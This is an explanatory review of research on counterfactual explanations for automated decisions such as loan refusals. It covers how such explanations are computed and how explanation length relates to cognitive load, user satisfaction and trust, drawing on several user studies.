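# Why people may reject a counterfactual explanation that is too long, and which one to show first

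## What is a counterfactual explanation, and what makes one long?

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for an automated system to decide otherwise. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example of a bank that turns down someone who earns £30,000 a year and tells them it would have offered the loan at £45,000. The applicant learns which fact led to the refusal and what value would have been enough, without learning anything about the internal workings of the bank's model.

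Counterfactual explanations caught on quickly in explainable AI, the branch of computer science that tries to make automated decisions understandable to people. Aryal and Keane (2023), in *"Even if" Explanations*, cite a survey that had already counted 350 papers on them. Most decisions have several counterfactuals, so designers have to choose which one to show the applicant first. They usually choose a short one, on the theory that short explanations are easier to read and that a reader who struggles may stop trusting the system. Whether the theory holds depends a good deal on how "short" and "trust" are defined.

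### Finding a counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell were responding to a legal debate over whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They thought it gave no binding right, and that the internal state of a model with millions of interacting variables was extremely hard to explain to a layperson. A counterfactual avoids that difficulty because it only describes how the decision depends on facts outside the model. They wanted counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it, or find out what to change before trying again.

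The idea comes from earlier work in philosophy. In the 1970s, David Lewis argued that "if she had struck the match, it would have lit" is true when the match lights in the possible world most like ours except that she struck it. Wachter and colleagues turned finding this "closest possible world" into a search problem. The most similar earlier method they found in machine learning was by Martens and Provost, and it looked for words whose removal from a web page would stop a classifier from labelling the page "adult".

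Write $f$ for the model and $x$ for the applicant's data, a list of features such as income and loan amount. A counterfactual is another list $x'$ for which $f(x')$ differs from $f(x)$. Plenty of lists meet that condition (a billionaire's would), so the search also asks for one close to $x$. If $f$ gives a score and $y'$ is the score the applicant needs, Wachter and colleagues solve

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x').$$

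The first term is a penalty for missing the target score and the second is a penalty for straying from the applicant's real data. In practice the program solves for $x'$, raises the weight $\lambda$, and repeats until the score is close enough to the target. For the distance they suggest

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k},$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, measures how far people's values of feature $k$ typically lie from the median. Dividing by it puts dollars, months and years on a common scale. If incomes typically lie $10,000 from the median, a raise of $20,000 counts as two units.

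The choice of distance largely determines how many features the counterfactual changes. If the features must change by six units in total and the distance squares each difference, putting the whole change on one feature gives a distance of 36, while spreading it evenly over six features gives 6, so the search favors spreading it. With absolute differences, as in the formula above, both give 6, and the search tends to put the change on whichever feature moves the score most per unit. Wachter and colleagues consider this an advantage of their formula, since a counterfactual with few changes is "much easier to communicate and comprehend", but they offer no study of readers to support this.

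The closest counterfactual can also be implausible, meaning that the altered case does not look like one that could occur. In one demonstration, researchers trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, and then asked what changes would have given each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the answer for one student included a race of 0.3, in a dataset that codes race as 0 or 1. When they restricted race to those two values, another student's answer included a grade average of 8.4.

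Several counterfactuals turn up for the same decision partly because of how the search works. Wachter and colleagues start it from many random points, and different starts can lead to different answers. But there would be several with any method, since there is usually more than one way to get a different result. Lim, Prade and Richard (2025), in *Ranking counterfactual explanations*, show this with eight invented defendants, modelled on a dataset of criminal risk scores. They accept as counterfactuals only the differences between a person and someone else in the data who received a different score. A young man with a "medium" score differs from a woman with a "low" score in two features, sex and race. He differs from an older man with a "high" score in four. Both comparisons validly explain how his score could have been different, but the shorter one lists only features he cannot change.

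### One refused loan, four candidates

Suppose a bank's model rejects an application for a $15,000 loan, and a search finds four candidate counterfactuals. All the figures are invented.

| Candidate | What would have had to differ | Number of changes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Income $61,000 instead of $38,000 | 1 |
| B | Card debt $1,500 instead of $4,000; loan $12,500 instead of $15,000 | 2 |
| C | Card debt $3,400 instead of $4,000; loan $14,000 instead of $15,000; term 42 months instead of 36; savings $1,800 instead of $1,500; open credit lines four instead of five; income $39,500 instead of $38,000 | 6 |
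| D | Age 41 instead of 27 | 1 |

Candidate A alters a single feature, but by about 60 percent. C alters six, none of them by more than a fifth. So the number of changes and the size of change can pull in opposite directions. The technical literature calls the first "sparsity" and the second "proximity", and Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, give the current formulas: sparsity is a plain count of the features that differ, and proximity is the sum of the differences. (Both run the unintuitive way round, so that a lower "proximity" means a closer case.)

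D is as short as A and plausible, since banks have plenty of 41-year-old customers. But it isn't feasible, because the applicant can do nothing except wait fourteen years. Wachter and colleagues foresaw this kind of case and proposed showing several different counterfactuals. D is still useful if the applicant wants to contest the refusal, because it is evidence that the model's decision depended on age. However, the fact that A leaves age unchanged is not evidence that age was irrelevant.

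### Four kinds of length

C is the long explanation by the number of changes counted in the table. Algorithms control this kind of length most directly, and researchers often use it as a proxy for difficulty. Aryal and Keane's 2023 list of requirements for a good explanation includes changing few features, ideally one, and they acknowledge that fewer "is assumed to be better for psychological reasons".

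The number of words in an explanation is separate from the number of features it changes. A takes 16 words when written as "If your income had been $61,000 instead of $38,000, the bank would have approved the loan", and C takes 51 in the same style. But a designer could also write C as "Small improvements to six items in your application would have changed the decision", which covers the same six changes in 13 words but is much less useful to the applicant. Liedeker and colleagues showed each explanation as a table that set the original case beside the altered one, with the changed features highlighted and a brief text alongside. Such a table takes up about the same room whether one feature changes or six.

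Experiments do not always separate the number of words in an explanation from the number of changes it recommends. In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024) asked 206 people to rate 30 counterfactual scenarios, among other things on a scale from "too simple" to "too complex". They varied both the length of the explanations and the number of recommendations to get a spread of answers. When a rater calls a scenario too complex, the rating alone therefore cannot show whether the length or the number of recommendations made it seem so.

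A sentence can also be hard to understand because of its construction. The usual test case is the semi-factual, an "even if" statement about a change that would *not* have altered the outcome. In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, Aryal and Keane (2026) contrast it with a counterfactual, using the example of a refused $70,000 loan. The counterfactual is that a request for $68,000 would have succeeded, while the semi-factual is that even a request for $10,000 would have failed. Both involve one feature and about the same number of words, but the reader of the semi-factual has to imagine a change, expect it to help, and then drop that expectation.

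"Even if" and "if only" explanations convey different messages. In experiments by McCloy and Byrne, which Aryal and Keane describe in their 2023 survey, people read about a man who had an allergic reaction to an ice-cream sundae. They judged his choice of dessert to be more of a cause when told that he would have been fine if only he had chosen something else, and less of one when told that he would have reacted even if he had chosen the banana split. So a study that finds "even if" explanations slower to read, or less popular, has compared two different messages as well as two sentence forms. An explanation can also gain words without gaining changes. In an example from the 2026 paper, a successful borrower learns that he could have asked for $65,000 instead of $20,000, and the elaborated version adds a clause giving the reason, which is that his credit score was good enough.

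The number of alternatives shown together also adds length. All four candidates in the table come to ten changes, and a reader who sees them side by side has to compare them as well as read them. Wachter and colleagues proposed offering several counterfactuals in case a single one is useless, but this gives the reader more to read, even if each one is brief. Researchers usually discuss this as "diversity", though they define the word differently. Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, use it for the availability of distinct alternatives, whereas Liedeker and colleagues compute it within a single counterfactual, as the degree to which the altered features are independent of one another.

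### Cognitive load and how to measure it

Cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands at a given moment, is supposed to connect any of these lengths to trust. The concept is widely used but has no generally accepted definition. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022) collected 68 definitions in *Human Mental Workload*. Most of them describe a relation between a person with limited working memory and attention and a task that uses some of both.

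Cognitive load theory, one of the theories in their survey, was developed by John Sweller for the design of teaching materials. It separates the load that belongs to the task itself (intrinsic) from the load that comes from its presentation (extraneous). A third part, germane load, is the effort of forming lasting knowledge. In candidate C, the six changes are intrinsic load, and cramming them into one 51-word sentence adds extraneous load. If that is right, a designer can make C easier to read without removing any of its changes. However, Longo and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether the three parts are independent or add up to a total.

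The easiest measure to record is response time, which is how long someone takes to read an explanation or answer a question about it. Response time is objective, but it depends on more than workload. Someone may linger over an explanation because it is confusing or because it is interesting, and it is impossible to tell which from the time alone.

Researchers can also ask participants to rate their own mental load. The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s for settings such as aircraft cockpits. Participants rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, performance, effort and frustration. In the full procedure, they then compare all 15 pairs of scales and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to their load. The number of times they pick a scale becomes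 its weight. Many researchers skip this step to save time and use the unweighted average, known as the "raw" TLX. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) examines this practice.

Skipping the weighting could matter for explanations. Reading a loan letter takes almost no physical effort, so physical demand would probably lose all five of its pairings and drop out of the weighted score, but it would still count for a sixth of the raw score. Suppose a longer explanation raises mental demand by 30 points out of 100 and doesn't change the other scales. The raw score rises by 5, while the weighted score rises by 10 if mental demand wins all its pairings. Both versions have the limits of self-report that Longo and colleagues describe: people usually answer after the task is over, and a rating of 60 may mean different things to different people.

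A third approach is to give people a second task, for example pressing a key whenever a tone sounds while they read. If the reading takes up more of their capacity, less is left over, and they respond to the tone later or miss it. This measures spare capacity fairly directly. According to Longo and colleagues, its drawbacks are that the second task can disturb the first and that it picks up only large changes in load. The difference between one altered feature and two may well be too small to register, so a null result from a second task is weak evidence that the extra feature was free. (There are physiological measures as well, such as pupil size, which grows with mental effort but also reacts to the lighting in the room.)

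### Trust, and trust in what

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) starts from a common definition of trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help its user in an uncertain situation. Researchers cannot observe an attitude, so they either ask about it or infer it from behaviour. Reported trust, which most papers call "perceived" trust, is what people say when asked. Demonstrated trust is what their actions show, typically when they follow the system's advice though they could have ignored it.

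Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, complains that most studies measure trust only with questionnaires. As an alternative, Miller describes a "trust fall" game in which participants first watch a machine work, then choose, for each new problem, whether to rely on its answer or solve the problem themselves. Miller cites experiments in which people's trust ratings did not match their choices. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) similarly argues that using one word for both attitudes and behaviour leaves readers unsure which a study investigated. Miller would still keep the questionnaires, because how much people think they trust a system affects whether they adopt it.

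More trust is not always better on either measure. Following a system when it is wrong is overreliance, and an explanation that encourages this does harm even if it scores well on a questionnaire. Miller concludes that a proper test must vary the system's quality and check that trust falls when the system gets worse.

Studies also measure trust in different things. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020) reviewed 21 experiments and found that 15 had measured trust in the model, while only 3 of the 17 that included explanations had measured trust in the explanation. Research on counterfactuals often measures something else. In the 2024 survey by Domnich and colleagues, "trust" meant agreement with the statement "I believe that the suggested changes would bring about the desired outcome". A person can believe this without trusting the system, or the reverse. The loan applicant may be quite sure that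 an income of $61,000 would have secured the loan and still regard the bank's model as unfair. Or they may think the model is sound but doubt that the fiddly adjustments in C would have changed its decision.

The two are probably linked over time. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a suggestion that is unrealistic, or that fails after someone has carried it out, can erode trust in the system that produced it. This is plausible, but they offer it as a reason to choose counterfactuals carefully, not as an experimental finding. The "trust score" among Liedeker and colleagues' metrics is a ratio of distances between the altered case and the training data, so it doesn't measure anyone's attitude.

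Demonstrated trust is hard to study in a case like the loan. In the usual experiment, a system gives advice and a person makes the decision, so accepting the advice counts as relying on it. In the loan case, the bank has already decided, so the applicant can show trust in candidate B only by paying off $2,500 of card debt and applying again for a smaller loan. That might take a year, which is too long to observe in a survey like the one by Domnich and colleagues, which took people 42 minutes on average.

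## What do people look for in a counterfactual?

Computer scientists have published hundreds of methods for generating counterfactuals but have tested few of them on people. Domnich and colleagues cite a 2021 review of 100 studies of these methods, only 21 percent of which included a user evaluation. About 7 percent used one to compare methods. Domnich and colleagues' own survey, which took people 42 minutes, is unusually detailed because it asked for eight ratings of every counterfactual. They released the answers as a dataset called CounterEval.

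### The CounterEval ratings

Domnich and colleagues started from the output of counterfactual algorithms on standard datasets, including one on income and one on diabetes. They edited some of it so the 30 scenarios would include good and bad examples of most qualities. Some scenarios recommended a different age. Others changed linked features, such as hours studied and average grade, in opposite directions. In their sample question, a 31-year-old learns they would no longer be at increased risk of diabetes if their glucose fell from 173 to 130 and their insulin rose from 160 to 181. The notes beside the question give 166 as the top of the normal range for insulin, so an attentive reader had some reason to doubt the advice.

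The survey ran on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The researchers removed 10 of the 206 participants because their answers looked careless (one warning sign was calling a change of birthplace feasible), which left 196 people and 5,880 sets of ratings. Participants rated their overall satisfaction by how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 6, that a scenario "effectively explains how to reach a different outcome". The overall average was only 3.0, and averages for individual scenarios ranged from 1.4 to 5.2.

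In their 2025 analysis, Domnich and colleagues used linear regression to predict satisfaction from the other seven ratings. This method multiplies each rating by a weight and adds up the results. If a quality has a weight of 0.36, predicted satisfaction is 0.36 points higher when that quality is rated one point higher and the other ratings are the same. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in satisfaction that the formula accounts for.

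| Rating | Weight with all seven ratings | Weight without feasibility and trust |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.36 | – |
| Feasibility | 0.36 | – |
| Completeness | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Complexity | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Consistency | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Fairness | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Understandability | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| $R^2$ | 0.76 | 0.58 |

Feasibility and trust clearly matter most. The trust rating was about the suggested changes, not the system, so people seem to want changes that they can make and that will work.

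The weight for trust is probably too high, though, because the trust and satisfaction questions overlap. Someone who thinks the changes wouldn't work is unlikely to agree that the scenario explains how to reach a different outcome. People also gave all eight ratings of a scenario together, always in the same order. Ratings of feasibility, trust, consistency, fairness and completeness rose and fell together, and Domnich and colleagues think this is because people form one general impression of an explanation. If so, the separate weights are only a rough guide to what produced that impression.

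Completeness matters too, but the survey's sample question defined it narrowly, as whether an explanation is sufficient in explaining "how to achieve the desired outcome". Candidate B from the loan example (less card debt and a smaller loan) could be rated fully complete on that definition without covering every reason for the refusal. In *iFlip* (2026), which borrowed three of these ratings for counterfactuals about news articles, raters instead judged whether the counterfactual sufficiently explained the model's decision. That is closer to the usual meaning of completeness, but *iFlip* had only three human raters.

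The negative weight for understandability doesn't mean that people dislike clear explanations. The researchers worded every scenario as clearly as they could, and none averaged below 3.9 out of 6 for understandability. They included the question mainly to catch participants with poor English. CounterEval contains almost no scenarios that are hard to read, so it can't be used to tell whether difficult wording lowers satisfaction.

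### Does complexity matter?

Complexity got a weight of only 0.08, but the regression is the wrong tool for judging how it affects satisfaction. The other ratings run from bad to good, whereas complexity runs from −2 (too simple) through 0 (ideal) to +2 (too complex). If people like the middle best, satisfaction should rise up to 0 and fall after it, and a straight line cannot fit that pattern. Domnich and colleagues conclude that complexity is "relatively independent" of the other qualities, and that extra detail need not lower satisfaction as long as the explanation stays feasible and believable. If they are right, designers have less reason to prefer short counterfactuals.

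Suppose, as an invented example, that satisfaction is exactly $5 - c^2$, where $c$ is the complexity rating. An explanation rated 0 gets 5, one rated −1 or +1 gets 4, and one rated −2 or +2 gets 1. With one explanation at each of the five ratings, the best-fitting straight line is flat, so complexity appears to have no effect even though it completely determines satisfaction. Without the explanation at +2, the line rises by one point per step and predicts a satisfaction of 6 at +2, where the true value is 1.

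CounterEval is closer to the lopsided version. Its scenarios averaged −0.26 for complexity, and the most complex one averaged only 0.84, so people found the set slightly too simple on the whole. In such a sample, a preference for the middle would produce a small positive weight. The study's histograms fit this reading, because satisfied raters mostly put complexity near 0, while dissatisfied raters used both ends of the scale more often.

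However, Domnich and colleagues also tried a random forest, which can fit curves, and it predicted satisfaction no better than the straight-line formula ($R^2$ was about 0.72 for both on scenarios the models had not seen). So complexity probably adds little in any form once the other ratings are known. This doesn't show that satisfaction is independent of complexity, because an explanation that seems too simple may also get a low rating for completeness, which the formula already counts. Anyone could test this on the public data by replacing the complexity rating with its distance from 0 and leaving completeness out.

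Even then, there would be little data on long explanations, because people found so few scenarios too complex. Some raters also called nearly every scenario complex while others called the same scenarios simple, so there may be no single ideal length for everyone.

### Small changes as plans and as reasons

Methods that search for the closest counterfactual assume that people will accept and act on the one that asks least of them. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, tested this assumption with 362 people in Japan who were interested in a car loan. ("Recourse" is the usual term for a counterfactual meant as a plan for reversing a decision.)

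The participants imagined applying for a two-year loan worth a third of their annual income. They submitted 16 facts about themselves, such as education, position at work, working hours and whether they used LinkedIn. Two weeks later, everyone received a rejection and five plans. Each plan showed the participant's profile beside that of another person from a pool of 4,057, with the differences highlighted. One plan changed as few features as possible, one made the smallest total change, and the researchers picked the other three at random. The plans changed from 1 to 14 features.

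Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how reasonable each plan was as an explanation for the rejection and how willing they would be to carry it out. The researchers left out 72 plans that contained a change the participant considered impossible, and fitted curves to the remaining 1,738. Neither the number of changes nor the size of change had a detectable relation to how reasonable the plan seemed ($p = 1.00$ and $p = 0.35$). Willingness to act was highest for the smallest plans, then fell as plans grew before levelling off.

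The comments help explain the gap between the two answers. One participant's plan only increased telework from less than two hours a day to between two and four. The participant wrote "Almost same" and gave it the lowest score as an explanation. Another, told to have a university degree instead of one from a junior college, wrote "That's it?" But someone whose plan had ten changes, including a rise from employee to company president, gave it the top score as an explanation because "the career is too different". Participants were more willing to act on short plans. One whose plan only added working hours would have done it "in a heartbeat", while others thought the long plans took too much time and money or had too many items.

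However, none of the plans gave the real reason for the rejection. The imaginary bank refused any loan above a quarter of the applicant's income, and Tominaga and colleagues told nobody about this rule. They drew the plans from people who earned at least a third more than the participant, but left income out of the profiles so that it wouldn't appear in every plan. The participant was therefore right to doubt that telework had decided the matter. A short counterfactual that named income might have been much easier to believe, so the study is weak evidence that people distrust explanations because they are short, and better evidence that people can find a plan easy to carry out but not believe it explains the rejection.

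The study also can't separate the number of changes from their total size, because each extra altered feature adds to the total. So it doesn't show whether the loan applicant would rather make candidate A's one large change or candidate C's six small ones.

### Exact values and ranges

Most counterfactuals give exact values, such as a loan of $12,500. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) compared these with counterfactuals that give a range for each feature, where any combination of values within the ranges would bring approval. They analyzed answers from 252 US adults recruited through Prolific. Each participant saw 12 loan applications that a model had refused based on four features: the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the loan amount and the loan term. About half saw exact values and the rest saw ranges. Each person saw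 the explanations in only one format, either a table, a sentence or a set of number lines.

With ranges, people answered 9.2 of 12 test questions correctly on average, against 5.5 with exact values. They also rated their understanding higher (18.3 against 13.5 on a 25-point scale) and were more satisfied. Their reported trust was higher too, though the effect was small. VanNostrand and colleagues measured trust by agreement with "I trust the decisions made by the algorithm", so this rating is about trust in the system, unlike the trust rating in CounterEval.

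Part of the difference in test scores comes from what the questions asked. In four of them, participants had to say which feature of an approved application would be most likely to cause a refusal if it changed slightly. Unlike an exact value, a range shows how close each feature is to the point where the decision changes. So the scores partly reflect how much information people had, not just how well they understood it. Still, a real applicant would want that information. Someone who follows candidate B but gets their card debt down to only $1,600 can't tell from an exact target of $1,500 whether they would be approved.

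Ranges didn't slow people down, even though a range takes two numbers and an exact value takes one. Visual form did affect time, with participants spending 8.2 minutes on the test questions with sentences and 6.0 minutes with number lines. But the researchers detected no effect of form on satisfaction ($p = 0.50$) or trust ($p = 0.27$). This is only weak evidence against the theory that slower reading lowers trust, because participants who saw only sentences had no easier version to compare them with.

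Advice that made no sense to people bothered them more. In their written comments, 69 of the 252 wondered why the explanation gave the values it did. They objected especially to counterintuitive suggestions, such as asking for a larger loan to get approved. A few suspected that the system was "predatory" or "sketchy". Such advice may be accurate, since a bank might turn down a loan that is too small to be profitable, but the explanations gave no reasons.

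### Coherence and feasibility

A counterfactual can also seem wrong because its parts don't fit together. Researchers call one coherent if linked features change together in a believable way. Förster and colleagues tested this in a 2021 study of house prices with 46 participants. *Evaluating the Practicality of Counterfactual Explanations* (Spreitzer, Haned and van der Linden, 2022) reports that participants guessed whether each case was real or computed, and said whether it was suitable for explaining the outcome. According to Domnich and colleagues, coherent explanations went with higher satisfaction.

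Spreitzer and colleagues compared the method of Wachter and colleagues with a newer one called CARE, which adjusts linked features together. Participants found CARE's counterfactuals more practical. But CARE offered five alternatives for each decision where the older method offered one, and it was also set never to change race or gender or to lower anyone's age. Any of these differences could explain the preference.

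In CounterEval, the closest rating is consistency, which means that the parts of an explanation don't contradict each other. Its weight rises from 0.07 to 0.32 when the formula leaves out feasibility and trust. This is likely because people mark down an inconsistent explanation for looking impossible to follow or unlikely to work, so the feasibility and trust ratings already account for most of the effect of inconsistency.

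If people do value coherence, the explanation with the fewest changes won't always satisfy them. Someone who earned $61,000 instead of $38,000 would probably also have more savings and less card debt. Candidate A changes only income. A method such as CARE might well change savings and card debt too, which would make the case more believable but the explanation longer.

Feasibility is harder to build into an algorithm because it depends on the person. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), one participant ruled out any income rise above 20 percent because it would mean changing jobs, and another ruled out credit scores above 780 because reaching them would take years of on-time payments. The first participant would therefore rule out Candidate A, which requires a 60 percent raise, no matter how short the explanation is.

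### What people prefer and what helps them

In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) studied how people use counterfactuals as well as whether they like them. Participants played career counselors to students who had failed to get an internship. Each student's résumé rated four skills from zero to five stars, and the participant chose up to four courses over three semesters to improve it. Speed mattered because the students were at risk of eviction. Participants earned a bonus of 5 cents for a plan that worked in two semesters, 1 cent for one that worked in three, and nothing for one that failed.

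The first experiment, with 100 participants after exclusions, compared counterfactuals with "reason codes", a ranked list of the three most important skills. The counterfactual described one improved résumé that would have succeeded. Neither explanation accounted for when the college offered each course. In half of the tasks, the student could follow the counterfactual in two semesters. In the other half, following it took three, although a different plan would have taken two.

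People succeeded about equally often with counterfactuals (78.5 percent) and reason codes (77.2 percent). When the timetable suited the counterfactual, plans were slightly faster with counterfactuals (2.00 semesters) than with reason codes (2.08). When it didn't, successful plans averaged 2.90 semesters with counterfactuals and 2.47 with reason codes. Most participants with a counterfactual simply followed it, while those with reason codes more often considered the timetable. Even so, 74 percent of participants said they preferred counterfactuals, mainly because they were specific.

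In another experiment, 102 participants worked with either reason codes or two counterfactuals side by side. The success rate was 88.1 percent with the counterfactuals and 72.3 percent with reason codes. If one of the two counterfactuals suited the timetable, people usually found it and made faster plans than with reason codes (2.13 semesters against 2.34). If neither did, their plans were much slower (2.95 against 2.36). Again, about three quarters preferred the counterfactuals. A third comparison was between reason codes and a bar chart that also showed how much each skill mattered. The chart didn't significantly improve the success rate and led to slightly slower plans when the timetable was awkward, but 76 percent preferred it.

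In every comparison, most people preferred the format with more information, whether or not it helped them. The procedure may have favored this result. When Upadhyay and colleagues asked for preferences, they showed a résumé and both explanations but no timetable, so participants could not see the circumstance in which counterfactuals did badly. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that reason codes take more mental steps to act on and people often dislike the effort. This remains a guess because they did not measure effort.

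A loan applicant can have the same problem. Candidate A looks specific and helpful, but the bank's system has no record that the applicant cares for a child and can't work more hours. If the letter shows only A, the applicant may not realize that paying off card debt and asking for a smaller loan would also have worked.

### Ratings and choices

The studies differ in how close they come to observing a decision.

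| Study | What participants did | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Domnich and colleagues | Rated 30 scenarios about imaginary people | Ratings |
| Tominaga and colleagues | Rated five plans built from their own profiles | Ratings, including stated willingness to act |
| Spreitzer and colleagues | Rated two methods, then named a favorite | Ratings and a stated preference |
| VanNostrand and colleagues | Answered questions with correct answers, then gave ratings | Test scores and ratings |
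| Upadhyay and colleagues | Planned courses for a bonus, then named a favorite | Choices and a stated preference |

The studies disagree most clearly on whether people's opinions are a good guide to what helps them. VanNostrand and colleagues found that participants who felt they understood more scored higher, and that the better-performing format was also more popular. Upadhyay and colleagues found that the popular format did worse whenever the timetable interfered with the course plans. The results probably differ because of the tasks. Participants could answer the loan questions from the explanation alone, but the course plans also depended on a fact that the explanation left out. Real applicants usually face such missing facts too, so a high rating is weak evidence that a counterfactual will help them.

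The other apparent conflict, between CounterEval and the car-loan study, comes from their asking different questions. CounterEval asked whether people trusted that the changes would work, and found that trust and feasibility go together. The car-loan study asked whether a plan explained the rejection, and found that people were willing to act on short plans that they didn't accept as reasons. Someone planning to reapply needs a good answer to the first question, and someone deciding whether to contest a refusal needs a good answer to the second.

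None of the studies followed people who had lost a loan or a job because of an automated decision. Tominaga and colleagues came closest by using participants' own profiles, but those participants were paid 100 yen and risked nothing by saying they would work longer hours or sit an English test.

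## How much effort does a longer explanation cost its reader?

Upadhyay and colleagues could only guess how much effort it takes to use an explanation. Other researchers have measured it, mostly by timing people as they worked with explanations of different sizes. Few of these studies used counterfactual explanations, so most of the evidence applies to counterfactuals only by analogy.

Some methods produce counterfactuals far longer than candidate C. *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) compares several methods on medical data. Its own method changes 2.37 features on average, NICE changes 11.87, FACE changes 55.68, and the method of Wachter and colleagues changes 61.62, even though they chose their distance formula partly to keep the number down. The paper calls the last three "practically unusable" for clinicians because cognitive load rises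 with length, and it cites two earlier papers for this claim. Few people would doubt it for 62 changes, but a bank choosing between candidates A and C needs to know whether six changes are noticeably harder to read than one.

### Keeping two cases in mind

People who hear "if there are oranges, then there are pears" tend to picture both fruits. When they hear "if there had been oranges, then there would have been pears", they also take it to mean that there were no oranges and no pears. According to Johnson-Laird and Byrne's mental model theory of reasoning, people understand the counterfactual by representing both the imagined situation and the real one. *Understanding Counterfactuality*, a review of the experiments, finds a good deal of support for this but notes that proponents of a rival account, the suppositional theory, dispute it.

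Orenes, García-Madruga and colleagues (2019), in *The Comprehension of Counterfactual Conditionals*, tracked people's eyes to test whether they consider two cases when they hear a counterfactual. In the first experiment, 24 students in Tenerife listened to short stories while looking at four pictures. One showed an orange and a pear, and another showed the same fruits crossed out. After a counterfactual, some students looked at both pictures, and their eyes began moving to the crossed-out one within half a second. Others looked only at the fruits that weren't crossed out. Many people, though not all, seem to consider two cases.

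In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) apply the theory to automated decisions. They argue that a counterfactual takes effort because the reader has to compare reality with the suggested alternative and infer what made the difference. Candidate A requires one such comparison, between incomes of $38,000 and $61,000. Candidate C requires six, so its reader has to consider twelve values and two outcomes.

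That may be more than people can hold in mind at once. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller estimated that short-term memory holds about seven items. A 2001 reanalysis by Nelson Cowan put the number nearer four, according to Nielsen's *Cognitive Load Is a Budget, Not an Enemy*. But an item can be a group of smaller things. For example, the letters CIAFBINSA are easy to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*). A loan applicant might similarly group C's changes into "borrow a bit less" and "have a bit more money". They can also look back at the letter, so there is probably no fixed number of changes at which a counterfactual becomes unreadable.

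Some comparisons are also harder to understand than others. Warren and colleagues showed 127 volunteers the output of an invented app that predicted whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving. People understood explanations about categories, such as whether the drinker had a full stomach, more easily than explanations about quantities, such as body weight. If this holds for loans, "a good credit rating instead of a bad one" is easier to take in than "a score of 4.6 instead of 3.4", although an algorithm counts each as one change. All six of C's changes are quantities, like the credit score.

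The same experiment suggests that considering two cases doesn't always help. People who had seen counterfactuals predicted the app's later decisions better than people who had seen no explanation, but no better than people who had seen plain causal statements, such as "John was over the limit because he drank 5 units".

### Timing people as they use rule lists

The most detailed timings come from two studies by overlapping groups of researchers. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2018), Lage, Chen and colleagues asked people to help a system recommend meals to aliens, so that nobody could rely on what they already knew about food. Participants saw some facts about an alien and a list of rules linking such facts to the foods it wanted. In one type of question they predicted a meal that would satisfy the alien, and in another they checked whether a given meal would.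 In the third, they had to say whether a change to one of the facts would change the alien's satisfaction with the meal.

The researchers recruited 150 people for each of three experiments and kept only those who answered enough practice questions correctly, which left 59, 62 and 70. One experiment used rule lists of 2, 5 or 10 lines. Another varied the number of new concepts in the list. For example, the list might define "windy" as "coughing or checking the news" and then specify what the alien eats when it is windy. The third varied how often terms were repeated.

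Narayanan and colleagues had earlier run a similar study, recruiting 600 people and analyzing data from 452 of them. They asked only the checking question, but they also tried a medical version in which the system recommended drugs.

| Addition | Extra seconds, Lage and colleagues | Extra seconds, Narayanan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 3.3–3.8 |
| One more item in a rule's conclusion | 1.6 | 1.3–1.7 |
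| One more repetition of a term | 0.9 | 2.1–2.4 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 | 4.6–8.4 |
| Defining concepts on separate lines instead of spelling them out in place | 7.9 | 11.8–15.3 |
| "Would the answer change?" instead of predicting | 13.7–19.9 | Not tested |

Some of these figures are less certain than others. Lage and colleagues ran 33 statistical tests, so they counted a result as significant only if its $p$-value was below about 0.0015. The extra second per line ($p = 0.003$) narrowly misses that threshold. The extra time for a new concept easily meets it, as does the extra time per line in the study by Narayanan and colleagues. An added line therefore almost certainly slows readers, but the size of the delay differs more than threefold between two very similar studies.

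Separate definitions slowed people down, although both groups of researchers had expected them to speed people up, or at least to be easier to follow. The extra line that a definition adds may be part of the reason, but Narayanan and colleagues thought the effect was too large for that alone. A bank that writes "if your utilization had been 30 percent" and explains "utilization" in a footnote may therefore make its letter harder to read, even though the main sentence is shorter.

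In the study by Lage and colleagues, extra lines had no detectable effect on accuracy ($p = 0.84$), but people were less accurate on "Would the answer change?" questions than on prediction questions. The odds of a correct answer were lower by between about half and four fifths, depending on the experiment. For someone who gets 90 percent of prediction questions right, this would mean getting between 62 and 82 percent of the "Would the answer change?" questions right. These questions always came last in each set of three, so practice should have made them easier, if anything.

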